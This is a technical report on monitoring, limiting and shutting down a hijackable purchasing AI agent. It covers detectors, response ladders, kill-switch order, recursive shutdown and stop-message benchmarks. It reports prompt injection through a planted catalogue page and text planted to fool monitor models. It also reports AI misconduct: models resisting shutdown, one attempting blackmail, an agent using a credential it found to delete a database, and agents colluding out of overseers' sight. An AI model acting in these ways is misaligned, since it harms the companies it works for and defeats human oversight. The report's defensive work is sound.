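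The best-known case against hard limits is China's stock market circuit breaker. From January 4, 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index passed both levels on the first day and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from January 8, and one of its reasons was that investors had sold early as the index approached the threshold. The two levels were also so close that after the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market. But share prices were under pressure for other reasons that week, and nobody can say how far they would have fallen without the rule.

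Research on related limits suggests the opposite. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading in Chinese shares tended to calm down as a price neared its daily limit, which restricts the price of one share but does not halt the market. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a simulation study, found price limits and market halts about equally good at preventing falls when both used the same price range and time period. But it also cites work on traders who hurry to sell when an index nears its halt level. A halt therefore seems more likely to help when an error causes the fall than when many investors want to sell anyway.

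Limits on agents could cause a similar rush. A manager who sees that the day's budget is running out may submit tomorrow's orders today. In Heng's experiment, the running count instead made the agents use fewer commands, but they had no competitors for the budget outside their own team.

### What limits miss

A hard limit does not stop harm that stays below it. The purchasing agent's daily limit of €100,000 is about €20,000 above its normal spending, so an attacker who can place orders with an approved supplier could spend an extra €400,000 over 20 working days without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to €85,000 would reduce that total to €100,000 but would block legitimate orders on busy days.

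Limits also fail to stop harm measured in a unit they don't count. A spending cap would not have stopped the agent that erased PocketOS's database, because deleting files costs nothing. Heng ran into the same problem by accident in a first round of 27 runs, where the safeguard counted entries in an internal ledger instead of commands. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20, and the safeguard made no difference. A company should list the damage each tool can do before it chooses what to count, so that a tool that deletes files has a limit on deletions.

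Business pressure can weaken a limit that was right at first. Blocked orders annoy people, who don't see the losses the limit prevents until something goes wrong. If the company raises the hourly cap from €20,000 to €60,000 for the Christmas season and forgets to lower it, the same malfunction costs three times as much in March.

The EU regulation addresses this pressure by letting a firm send an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. The purchasing company could let a manager release a single blocked order in the same way. If it has to raise the cap for a whole season, the higher cap should expire on a fixed date, as the agent's permission to pay does.

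## Combining the controls into one decision

No single kind of control covers all three faults. For the purchasing agent, the table shows what each kind detects, how soon, and what it misses.

| Fault | Trend-based control | Anomaly-based control | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Detects a rising average price within days or weeks. Misses drift that a moving baseline follows. | Detects drift only when it produces an odd order, perhaps weeks later. Misses steps that are each plausible. | Detects drift when spending passes a cap, after months or never. |
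| Compromised tool | Detects small changes over many sessions, such as creeping prices. Misses a single diverted payment. | Detects odd calls within one session. Misses false data in the right format. | Blocks a changed tool definition or an unapproved bank account before any harm. Misses false facts about an approved supplier. |
| Cascading economic harm | Detects a growing number of orders, within minutes if it counts by the minute. Misses a sudden burst if it runs once a day. | Detects a burst of orders or retries within seconds. Misses ordinary orders that many agents place at once. | Stops one company's spending at the cap. Misses losses at other companies. |

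Drift can stay under every limit for a long time. In the earlier example, where the average order rises by €1 each working day, the company overspends by about €1 million before the agent reaches the daily limit. Even then, a typical order is still far below the €1,000 that needs a manager's approval.

Comparing a tool's definition with the approved copy counts as a hard limit here. Neither that check nor a list of approved accounts detects false information about the goods. If an intruder changes the catalogue to show that gloves are about to run out, the agent may buy too many from the right supplier, at a normal price, and pay the right account.

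Anomaly-based controls can miss a cascade because each company has only its own records. If 30 companies' agents react to the same false shortage by doubling their glove orders, each company's detector finds only one fairly large order.

### Counting alarms

The simplest way to combine controls is to count how many raise an alarm. Suppose three independent controls each flag 1% of healthy sessions, and any one of them can stop the agent. A healthy session then has a 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% chance of being stopped, which gives the purchasing agent about six false alarms a day instead of the two it would have with one control.

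Requiring agreement lowers the number of false alarms but misses more attacks. If two independent detectors each catch 80% of hijacked sessions, both catch only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The next table applies several rules to independent detectors that each catch 80% of hijacked sessions and flag 20% of healthy ones:

| Rule | Hijacked sessions caught | Healthy sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are hijacked |
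|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% | 5% |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% | 25% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 10% | 15% |

Triggering a response when either of two detectors raises an alert suits a response that causes little disruption, such as a four-second check of a payment, while more disruptive responses suit a rule that requires both alerts. Hard limits should apply regardless of the detectors, because a payment to an unapproved account breaks the rule even if neither detector raises an alert.

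The share of healthy sessions that raise at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of the controls' individual false-alarm rates, even when the controls are not independent. A company that can tolerate false alarms in 3% of healthy sessions can therefore allow three controls 1% each without knowing how they are related. Combining detectors does not guarantee a higher catch rate, however. In the worst case, two detectors that each catch 80% miss the same cases, so raising an alarm when either one fires still catches only 80%.

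Each signal should also have its own threshold. Suppose response times often score 5 in healthy sessions, while payment destinations almost never score above 1. A shared threshold of 5 would miss a destination score of 3, even though that is far more unusual than a response-time score of 5. In 874 runs with injected faults, Dubey found that adding signals about the content of tool results, with a separate threshold, raised the detection of content faults from 27% to 58%. The rate reached only 45% when the new signals shared one false-alarm budget with the old ones.

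### Combining evidence by odds

Counting gives every alarm the same weight, although some signals are much stronger evidence than others. Bayes' rule weighs each signal by how much likelier it is under attack:

odds after the signal = odds before × (share of hijacked sessions with the signal / share of healthy sessions with it)

If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, the odds that a given session is hijacked are 2 to 98, or 0.0204, before any detector fires. A detector that flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 20% of healthy ones is four times as likely to fire on a hijacked session. Its alarm therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 0.082, which is a probability of about 8%.

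Suppose the agent also orders a different quantity from the one the manager requested, and that this happens in 40% of hijacked sessions and 1% of healthy ones. If the two signals are independent, the mismatch multiplies the odds of a hijack by 40, to 3.27, which raises the probability from 8% to about 77%. A matching quantity would be weak evidence that the session is healthy, lowering the probability of a hijack from 8% to about 5%.

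The result is sensitive to the rates for healthy sessions. If the mismatch occurred in 2% of them instead of 1%, the final probability would be 62%. Signals that are rare in healthy sessions affect the result most, but a company needs many healthy sessions to measure how rare they are.

### When detectors share their inputs

The multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent among healthy sessions and, separately, among hijacked ones. Detectors that read the same material often violate this condition. For example, if the second signal appears only in sessions the first detector has already flagged, the first alarm adds no information once the second has fired, and the probability is 45% instead of 77%.

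*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in a related field, rating the severity of network attacks. Its two classifiers used different methods but the same 30 features and training data. One was wrong in 19.3% of 82,332 cases and the other in 19.7%. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, about 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. If two hijack detectors with 20% miss rates overlapped as much, an "either of two" rule would catch about 86% of attacks, compared with 96% if their misses were independent.

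Shared errors also undermine the common practice of calling in a person when two detectors disagree. In McDonnell and colleagues' full system, 57% of errors occurred when the two classifiers agreed. Making one classifier larger improved its accuracy slightly, but the two then disagreed less often and their errors became more alike.

Dubey's results show a similar overlap for agents. Of 1,002 injected faults, the CUSUM monitor and the memoryless monitor both caught 372, exactly one caught 330, and neither caught 300. If their misses had been independent, about 204 faults would have escaped both.

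Giving detectors different sources can help more than giving them different models. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had four small models check payments against three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal. Each of the twelve monitors read one source. A forged source could reliably fool only the monitors that read it, so three models reading the same forged invoice might all approve the payment.

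Zanolini then used new data to test a rule that let a payment through only if the monitors that approved it had read at least two different sources. It was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the vote-counting rule. Both rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because many of these payments were under attack.

Attackers could also make the source rule block correct payments. The agent attached a written justification to each payment, which all twelve monitors read, and text planted there could make small models refuse correct payments. In one attack, only monitors that read a single source still approved, so no rule for those twelve could both block every fraud and pass every correct payment. Adding a simple program that compared the payment's fields with the company's record solved this, because the planted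 text could not influence it. The tasks were synthetic and assumed that the original request was legitimate, so an unnecessary order with matching paperwork would pass every check.

### Layers that fail on different faults

A second control is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Dubey compared the statistical monitor with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on one collection of runs. The judge caught all 21 cases of injected goal drift but only 18% of cases of context corruption, where the agent read faulty material. The monitor caught every case of context corruption, but it did much worse on malformed tool data elsewhere, so its perfect score may not carry over to other agents.

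Overall, the judge caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. Dubey had earlier assumed rates of 90% and 2% when simulating a system that called the judge only when the monitor flagged a possible failure. With the assumed rates, the system caught 82% as many failures as judging every step would, using 8% of the calls. With the measured rates, the 82% fell to 43%.

Plain programs did better than the statistical monitor on tasks with checkable answers. One program recalculated the total that the agent reported from the tool results it had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call:

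| Control | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 healthy runs |
| Checks of totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after studying failures in these runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the totals check caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. A third program checked whether each tool result had a form the tool could return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of context corruption, nearly always within one step. Zero false alarms in 63 runs shows only that the true rate is probably below 5%, whereas zero in 1,825 puts it below about 0.2%.

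For the purchasing agent, similar programs could check that the payment equals the price times the quantity, that the quantity matches the manager's request, and that the agent read the supplier's reply before paying. These programs need no baseline and very little compute, so they can run on every order. They would still need the company's own records to catch a changed bank account.

### When a stop is worth its cost

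A probability alone doesn't determine whether to stop, because the decision also depends on what a stop would save. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss that a stop could still avoid, and C the cost of a wrongful stop. Continuing risks an expected loss of p × L. Stopping risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the stop is wrongful only if there is no fault. The agent should therefore stop when

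p × L > (1 − p) × C

If p is small, this is nearly the same as p × L > C. L excludes money already gone and in-flight actions that the stop cannot prevent.

An operator usually has several possible responses and should pick the one with the lowest expected total, which is its cost plus p times the loss that would remain. The following figures are invented and, for simplicity, include the cost of the response even if the fault is real. In read-only mode, the agent could still leak data through its searches. During a pause, an intruder who had copied the agent's credentials could still use them.

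| Response | Cost | Loss that remains if the fault is real | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | €0 | €20,000 | Below about 0.2% |
| Read-only mode | €20 | €8,000 | About 0.2% to 9.5% |
| Pause | €400 | €4,000 | 9.5% to 40% |
| Revoke credentials | €2,000 | €0 | Above 40% |

Easily reversible stops have low thresholds because using one by mistake costs little. At the 8% probability from the earlier example, read-only mode has the lowest expected cost, at about €620 compared with €700 for a pause. At 77%, revoking the credentials costs €2,000, while a pause would cost about €3,500.

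A detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, calculates the false-alarm rate at which stopping costs as much as it saves. The same calculation works for the purchasing agent. Suppose 10 in 4,000 sessions are bad, the detector catches 80% of them, and a pause saves €16,000 if the fault is real but costs €400. The detector then breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 8%, at which only about one alarm in 40 would be real. This assumes people keep taking the alarms seriously, which is doubtful when so few are real.

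Expected loss can also hide the risk of rare disasters. A 0.1% chance of losing €1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of €1,000, but losing €1 million could bankrupt a small company. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this by letting an agent proceed only if the expected loss is no higher than the cost of abstaining and the probability of a large loss is below a fixed limit.

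That study also considers whether more evidence is worth gathering. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that other researchers treat escalation as an optimal stopping problem. While the agent can still pay, each further €400 order carries an expected loss of about €30 at a probability of 8%. In read-only mode that loss falls to zero, so there is time for another check.

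The rule needs accurate inputs, and nobody can reliably price some harms, such as a leak of medical records. Hard limits are better for such harms because they do not require an estimate of p or L while the agent is running.

### A ladder of responses

A company can arrange its responses from the mildest to the most severe and decide in advance which controls trigger each one:

| Response | What the agent can still do | What triggers it |
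|---|---|---|
| Log | Everything | One weak signal, or a trend-based alarm about a slow fault |
| Slow down | Everything, at a lower rate | An unusual number of orders, or spending close to a cap |
| Read-only | Search and read, but not pay, email or delete | An anomaly-based alarm in one session |
| Pause | Nothing until a person resumes it | Spending that reaches a cap, or moderate evidence from several signals |
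| Revoke | Nothing, and its credentials no longer work | Strong evidence of a hijack or stolen credentials |
| Stop the fleet | No copy that shares the faulty part can act | The same fault in two copies, or a confirmed fault in a shared tool |

The trend-based alarm comes low on this ladder because slow drift leaves time for a review. When the average order is €10 too high, the agent wastes about €200 an hour. A half-hour pause would cost €400 and save only €100, so the agent can keep working while a person examines the alarm. The review still needs a deadline, or the drift will continue.

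Published systems use parts of such a ladder. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, lets them read live systems freely, requires approval for changes and forbids deletions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar response called "Narrow", in which the agent continues with fewer permissions. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives each monitor its own response. A run that wastes resources may end with the best result so far, while an agent that gets stuck may have to change its plan. The method limits how often it intervenes wrongly but doesn't guarantee that the response will help.

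The rules for escalating from one control to the next can weaken those controls. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that checks whether agents follow procedures, can block a call and end the run after repeated attempts. But one of its milder settings treats an immediate, identical retry as a deliberate override and lets it through. That would be dangerous for payments, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calls and would trigger the override. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) takes the safer approach of permanently blocking the call and alerting a person once the allowed retries run out.

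*RATION* (2026), an access-control system, blocks calls that break explicit rules. When the amount of activity is unusual, it only holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. After five such interventions, the threshold is about 7.6 times its original level. An operator who copies this method needs a fixed cap above the rising threshold.

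The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a different scale, from 0 to 5. The scale tracks seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, and drift. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators together, concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

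These levels describe how far a problem has spread, so they can't replace a company's own ladder. A single hijacked agent may need its credentials revoked at once even if the incident is isolated. Reports from elsewhere can still change the starting probability. If other customers of the same catalogue report a break-in, the purchasing company might raise it from 2% to 20%. An alarm from the detector would then bring the probability to 50% instead of 8%, which is high enough to justify revoking the credentials.

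### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

Stopping an agent also ends its useful work, so some researchers block only the harmful action and steer the agent towards a safe one. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes shopping tasks. In one task, an agent buying a shirt encounters an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills as well. The system traces the source of the product number in the order and blocks the purchase if the number came from the advertisement.

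Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a blocked action, using the open model Qwen3 235B. Ending the run lowered the share of completed tasks by 36.2 percentage points compared with no defence. Telling the agent only that it had violated a security policy lowered the share by 10.5 points, while explaining the broken rule and naming the permitted sources raised it by 6.5 points. Attacks almost never succeeded with any of the three responses, because the system blocked the harmful call in each case. But the rules were specific to each task, and a model wrote most of them with examples from the researchers. Writing equally good rules for open-ended work would be harder.

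The security company Check Point also argues for steering, with the kill switch as a last resort. According to ETN, a Finnish technology news site, Check Point's experiment found that offering agents a safe alternative stopped attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. This is a vendor's claim about an approach it promotes, and the article gives no figures. Check Point makes an exception for agents hijacked by an outsider, which it says should stop immediately and automatically.

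Dubey found that redirection works best when the agent has made a mistake but its tools are sound. In 55 failed runs, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts. Retrying alone fixed 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right answer, fixed 45%. But if a tool was broken, the agent fetched the same faulty result again. In a small test of five kinds of fault, retrying helped only with goal drift, where it worked in four of five cases.

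Feedback does not always preserve useful work. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that uses formally verified rules to check tool calls, cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% across six fields. But agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, down from 60.2% to 24.3%, even though they received feedback. In tests of *AgentGuard* (2026), which learns guardrails for programming agents, 55 of 300 runs lost useful work after an intervention. A likely reason is that feedback cannot help if the guard also blocks the correct action or if the agent gives up after the first refusal.

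The purchasing company could redirect its agent after a first rule violation and stop it after a second in the same session. If there is strong evidence of a hijack, the company should stop the agent without redirecting it first, because the planted instruction would still be in the agent's context and detailed feedback could help the agent find a way around the rule.

### One incident, minute by minute

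Suppose the company uses the thresholds above and runs ten copies of its agent, with six 30-second steps in each session. An intruder changes a glove's catalogue page so that agents order twice as many gloves as they should from an approved supplier.

| Time | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The intruder changes the page. The tool's definition stays the same, so the hash check passes. | None |
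| 11:02 | Copy B starts an order for a manager who asked for "the usual amount" of gloves. | None |
| 11:03 | Copy A starts an order for a manager who asked for ten boxes, worth €400. | None |
| 11:04 | Copy B pays €800 without an alarm. Copy A emails the supplier about 20 boxes, and the anomaly detector flags its session, raising the probability of a hijack to 8%. | Copy A becomes read-only |
| 11:05 | Copy A tries to pay €800. The quantity is twice the manager's request, which raises the probability to 77%. | The harness refuses the payment and revokes copy A's credentials |
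| 11:06 | A program searches the logs for other copies that opened the page. It finds copy B, which the company's rules now give a 20% probability of a hijack. | Copy B pauses |
| 11:07 | The program finds that copy B also ordered twice its usual amount. | All ten copies lose access to the catalogue |
| 11:37 | A reviewer finds the planted text. | The catalogue stays off until its owner removes the text |

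The company has paid €400 for gloves it doesn't need but may still be able to cancel that order. The half-hour review has also delayed about 100 orders across the ten copies.

The payments triggered none of the spending limits. The account was approved, and each payment was below the €1,000 approval threshold. Even if one copy had doubled every order, it would have spent €16,000 an hour, still under its hourly cap of €20,000. By the time it reached the daily limit of €100,000, after six and a quarter hours, it would have bought €50,000 of unneeded goods. A trend-based control on daily averages could not have raised an alarm before the evening.

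The anomaly detector alone would have made copy A read-only, but a follow-up check of the bank account would then have released the payment. The quantity check prevented this because it used the manager's request, which the intruder could not change. The example optimistically assumes that the detector works as well after three steps as after a whole session.

Copy B's payment went through because the detector missed it and the manager's request contained no number to compare. If the company had required a quantity on every request, the same check would have refused that payment too.

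## Stopping and restarting an agent

No single switch stops an agent completely, so a company has to use several in a sensible order. They should cover the agent's own components, its network routes, and any copies on other machines.

### An order for shutting things off

The order below starts where harm leaves the company and ends with the agent's own program.

| Order | Measure | What can still run afterwards |
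|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse the agent's tool calls and revoke its credentials | The agent; tokens that stay valid until they expire; credentials it found elsewhere |
| 2 | Close its network routes | Anything on the same machine, including file deletions |
| 3 | Disable its schedule and hold its queue | The current session |
| 4 | End its access to the model | Tool calls already under way; scripts the agent has started |
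| 5 | Stop its sub-agents and other copies | Copies on machines the company doesn't control |
| 6 | Save the working memory, then end the harness process | Actions that other systems have already accepted |

If the company cut model access first, payments would continue until the cut took effect. OpenAI's Control Room takes up to 35 seconds, during which an agent placing one €400 order a second could spend up to €14,000. A payment gateway can refuse the next call at once.

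Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. Many services can verify an access token without contacting its issuer, so revocation may only prevent the agent from getting its next token. If a token lasts an hour, the purchasing agent can place another 20 orders with it. The agent may also hold credentials that nobody gave it. According to Vallas in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, the agent in the PocketOS incident found an overly powerful credential in an unrelated file and used it to reach the production database. A company therefore can't rely on its list of issued credentials to show every credential its agent can use.

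Closing the network routes covers some of these gaps, because a valid token is useless to an agent that cannot reach the service. The company should leave one route open that lets the machine send its logs but receive nothing.

The company should disable the schedule before ending the process, because many servers run a program that restarts any process that stops. Otherwise, a new copy could be running within seconds. The company should hold the queue instead of deleting it, since it contains legitimate orders and may show what the agent was about to do.

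An agent cut off from its model can't make new choices, but a script it wrote earlier may keep placing orders. Ending the harness process may not stop that script either, so the company has to look for every program the agent started. The company ends the harness process last because doing so erases the working memory, which investigators may need.

This order suits harm done through tools and networks. If the agent is deleting files on its own machine, operators have to kill the process first. The six measures should also run from a single command, because the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, and no team could work through a checklist that quickly.

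### The British advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also treats stopping an agent as more than ending a process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions. Formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may require controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the model's infrastructure.

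Whether cutting an agent's internet connection also cuts off its model depends on where the model runs. If the purchasing company rents its model, the harness reaches it over the internet, so closing every outside connection also ends model access. If the model runs on the company's own machines, the agent can keep planning without an outside connection, and the company needs a separate way to break the internal link to the model. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, and the strictest combines a local model with no external network access. An agent at that level can do little harm outside, but cutting its internet connection would not stop it. The NCSC also advises, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which makes it easier to cut off one without the others.

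The NCSC also recommends measures that make it faster to stop an agent later, including a separate identity for each agent and the shortest workable lifetime for each credential. A proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, can add the credentials itself so that the agent never sees them. The company can then stop all requests at the proxy without tracking down copies of a password. This works only if the agent has no other route to the service.

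Operators should test that the routes they close are actually blocked. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* cites Anthropic's disclosure that some of its models reached live systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

### Orderly and immediate stops

An immediate stop interrupts the agent in the middle of whatever it is doing, while an orderly stop lets it first reach a safe point, such as the end of a session. Operating systems similarly distinguish between a signal requesting that a program exit and one forcing it to.

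Whether to stop an agent immediately or let it finish its session depends on what it could do in the extra time and what an interruption would damage. If drift has made orders €10 too expensive, letting the current three-minute session finish costs at most €10 and ensures that the manager gets a confirmation. A hijacked agent should be stopped immediately because it could use those three minutes to pay a stranger or send out the company's emails. An agent stuck in a loop that spends money quickly should also be stopped immediately, because it has no useful work left to finish.

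If a tool is compromised, the company can combine an immediate stop with an orderly one. It can withdraw the catalogue immediately from all ten copies of the agent, let sessions that never used the altered page finish, and end the others. An agent in the middle of a database change is harder to stop safely, because an interruption could leave the data inconsistent. An orderly stop is usually better in that case, unless the change itself is causing the harm.

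Every orderly stop needs a deadline. For example, the harness could stop accepting new orders, give the current session three minutes to finish, and then force it to end. The harness should also decide when the session has reached a safe point. If the model decides, an agent that never reports that it has finished can delay the stop until the deadline.

### Agents that start other agents

When an agent has started sub-agents, stopping the parent first can leave the children running untracked. Stopping only the children doesn't work because the parent can replace them. A recursive shutdown blocks the parent and all its descendants from starting new agents, stops the descendants and then the parent, and finally checks for any agents it missed.

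New agents have to be blocked from starting before the running ones are shut down. Suppose 40 sub-agents each start a new one every 30 seconds, adding 80 a minute. A program that ends one agent a second removes only 60 a minute and never catches up. If new starts are blocked first, it can end all 40 in 40 seconds.

A recursive shutdown depends on a complete record of which agent started which. The harness should keep that record outside the agents' control and add each new agent to it before that agent starts work. Two other measures limit the damage if the record has gaps.

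A limited lifespan ends each agent at a fixed time, even if nobody sends a stop command. If one agent starts another, the new agent's deadline must be no later than that of the agent that started it. If each agent instead received its own ten-minute lifespan, it could start a successor in its ninth minute, and the chain would never end. With an inherited deadline, all the agents stop within ten minutes of the first one starting, although someone may need to extend the deadline for a long task.

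A population cap limits how many agents can run at once. If each agent starts three others, a cap of 20 stops the growth in the third round. The cap needs a single counter that checks for a free place and reserves it in one operation. The cap also limits how long a recursive shutdown takes, which is at most 20 seconds if it stops one agent per second.

How far these measures reach depends on who governs the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone on the whole system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority. The purchasing company can shut down its own ten copies and all their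 sub-agents, but to stop a supplier's agent on a shared marketplace it needs the supplier or the marketplace to act. To stop a copy that has reached a stranger's server, it may have to ask a hosting company for help. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include populations of agents that replicate or capture shared infrastructure.

Even agents in one organisation may be connected in ways their operator doesn't know about. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* summarises METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A family tree of which agents started which would not show these links. Stopping one agent would leave its messages on the board for the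 others to read, so a stop has to cover shared storage too.

### Stops that need the agent's cooperation

All six measures in the table work without the model's cooperation, unlike a message telling the agent to stop, which the model must read and follow. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, including one that, according to Vallas, tried to blackmail a company executive when the model was about to be shut down.

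Someone who doesn't control an agent may have few ways to stop it. For example, a supplier whose website is under attack from somebody else's agent can try to block the traffic or put a message on its pages to make the agent stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* used a benchmark called KillBench to measure how often such messages work.

The agents in KillBench browsed imitation websites and attempted harmful tasks of eight kinds, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for security holes. There were 550 harmful requests and, as a control, 250 harmless tasks. The researchers put a stop message on the second page of each run, so that every agent still working at that point would see it. Their main measure leaves out agents that refused the task before reaching the message:

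halt rate = runs that stopped on first reading the message / runs that had not already refused

If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the remaining 60 stop when they read the message, the halt rate is 50%. An agent that stops later, after carrying out part of the task, does not count as a success.

The study compared four kinds of message. The first was a direct command to stop, written in the style of the instructions that attackers plant. The second was a legal notice that cited computer-crime laws. The third was a string of text that an algorithm had optimised on a smaller model to trigger refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude by itself that its task is illegitimate. The search used different models from those in the final test.

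The average halt rate varied about fivefold between models:

| Model | Harmful runs that continued to the end with no message | Average halt rate over the four messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8% | 46.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 92.7% | About 43% (derived from the other averages) |
| Qwen3.6 | 60.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5, with its safety training removed | Not reported | 19.0% |
| Gemma4 | 99.5% | 8.9% |

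Gemma4 almost never stopped by itself and rarely stopped when a message told it to, so the messages were least useful where an outside stop was most needed. Grok-4.3 was the exception, because it seldom refused a harmful task but often obeyed a message. It also produced the best single result, with AutoGuard stopping 98% of runs in a version of the agent that could see images of the pages.

Safety training explains only part of the differences. The Qwen3.5 variant without safety training still stopped in 39% of runs with AutoGuard and 36% with the direct command, but it almost never stopped for the legal notice. An instruction from the agent's operator had a larger effect. When the system prompt told agents to ignore stop signals on web pages, the average halt rate fell from 57% to 16% with AutoGuard and from 63% to 8% with the direct command. Anyone who deliberately runs a hostile agent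 can add such an instruction.

None of the messages spared harmless agents. The researchers tested this on GPT-5.2:

| Message | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised text | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The first column of figures differs from the halt rate defined above because it covers all harmful runs, including those where the agent had already refused. AutoGuard did the least damage to legitimate tasks for each harmful run it stopped, but the damage is still large when attackers are rare. If 20 of 1,000 agents visiting a supplier's website were hostile, AutoGuard would stop about 10 of them and cause about 555 legitimate tasks to fail.

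*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* suggests putting the message only on pages where harm concentrates, such as payment forms and bulk exports. However, most visitors to a supplier's payment page are customers, including the purchasing agent. Halt rates would probably be lower in real use than in the benchmark, because some agents would never open the page with the message. The benchmark also ran each combination of model, agent and message only once, and it measured whether agents stopped, not whether they had already done harm.

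These results also show a risk for the purchasing company. If its own agent obeys stop messages on web pages, any website can stop it. The company should give stop commands through a channel that only it controls and enforce them in software outside the model.

### What current products cut off

Several security companies now sell kill switches that work without the agent's cooperation. According to Cybernews, CrowdStrike's version lets a security team end an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network. These capabilities correspond to measures 6, 3 and 2 in the table. They would not affect payments the agent has already sent.

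JetStream Security takes a narrower approach. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the company's claim that its switch revokes a single agent's permissions and leaves the others running. The product links each agent's permissions to a responsible person and records every action with the time. JetStream also says the stop is reversible, which would make a false alarm less disruptive. These are vendors' descriptions, and neither article reports how quickly or completely the switches worked in a test.

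An executive at the security company Mitiga objects that a team first has to know which agent to stop, and afterwards has to prove what it did. If the purchasing company's ten copies share one account at the payment service, the service's ledger would show a bad payment but not which copy made it. The company would have to stop all ten or spend time searching its own logs. If each copy had a separate identity, as the NCSC recommends, the ledger would show which one made the payment.

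In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot objects instead to switches that stop too much. Large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, and shutting them all down because of one agent could do more damage than the incident. The executive recommends knowing exactly which credentials, tokens and network paths each agent can use and revoking only those. That is good advice when one agent is at fault, but if the fault is in a shared catalogue, stopping one copy leaves the other nine reading the same altered page.

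### Actions that outlive the stop

A stop does not cancel actions already under way, so the company needs a list of them, taken from the payment service's ledger and the suppliers' records as well as the agent's log. The list should go back to the start of the fault, not to the alarm. If an intruder altered the catalogue at 9:00 and the agent stopped at 11:00, the company has 40 orders to check, worth about €16,000.

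What the company can do about each action depends on how far it has gone:

| Action | Reversal, if there is still time | Compensation if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | Cancel it before it settles | Ask the recipient or the bank for the money back |
| An order for goods | Cancel it before dispatch | Return or resell the goods |
| An email containing a password | None | Change the password and check who has used it |
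| Deleted supplier records | Restore a backup | Rebuild the records from invoices and emails |

A compensating action makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. A refund returns the money, but the payment still took place, and the supplier may already have spent the money. When a task has several steps, the company should usually compensate for them in reverse order. For example, if the agent paid for goods and then booked a delivery, the company cancels the delivery before requesting the refund. A saga, in software engineering, is a series of steps that each have a compensating action prepared in advance.

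A person or a separate program, rather than the stopped agent, should handle cancellations and refunds, using separate credentials because the emergency stop has revoked the agent's. Each cancellation or refund also needs a fixed identifier, as each payment does.

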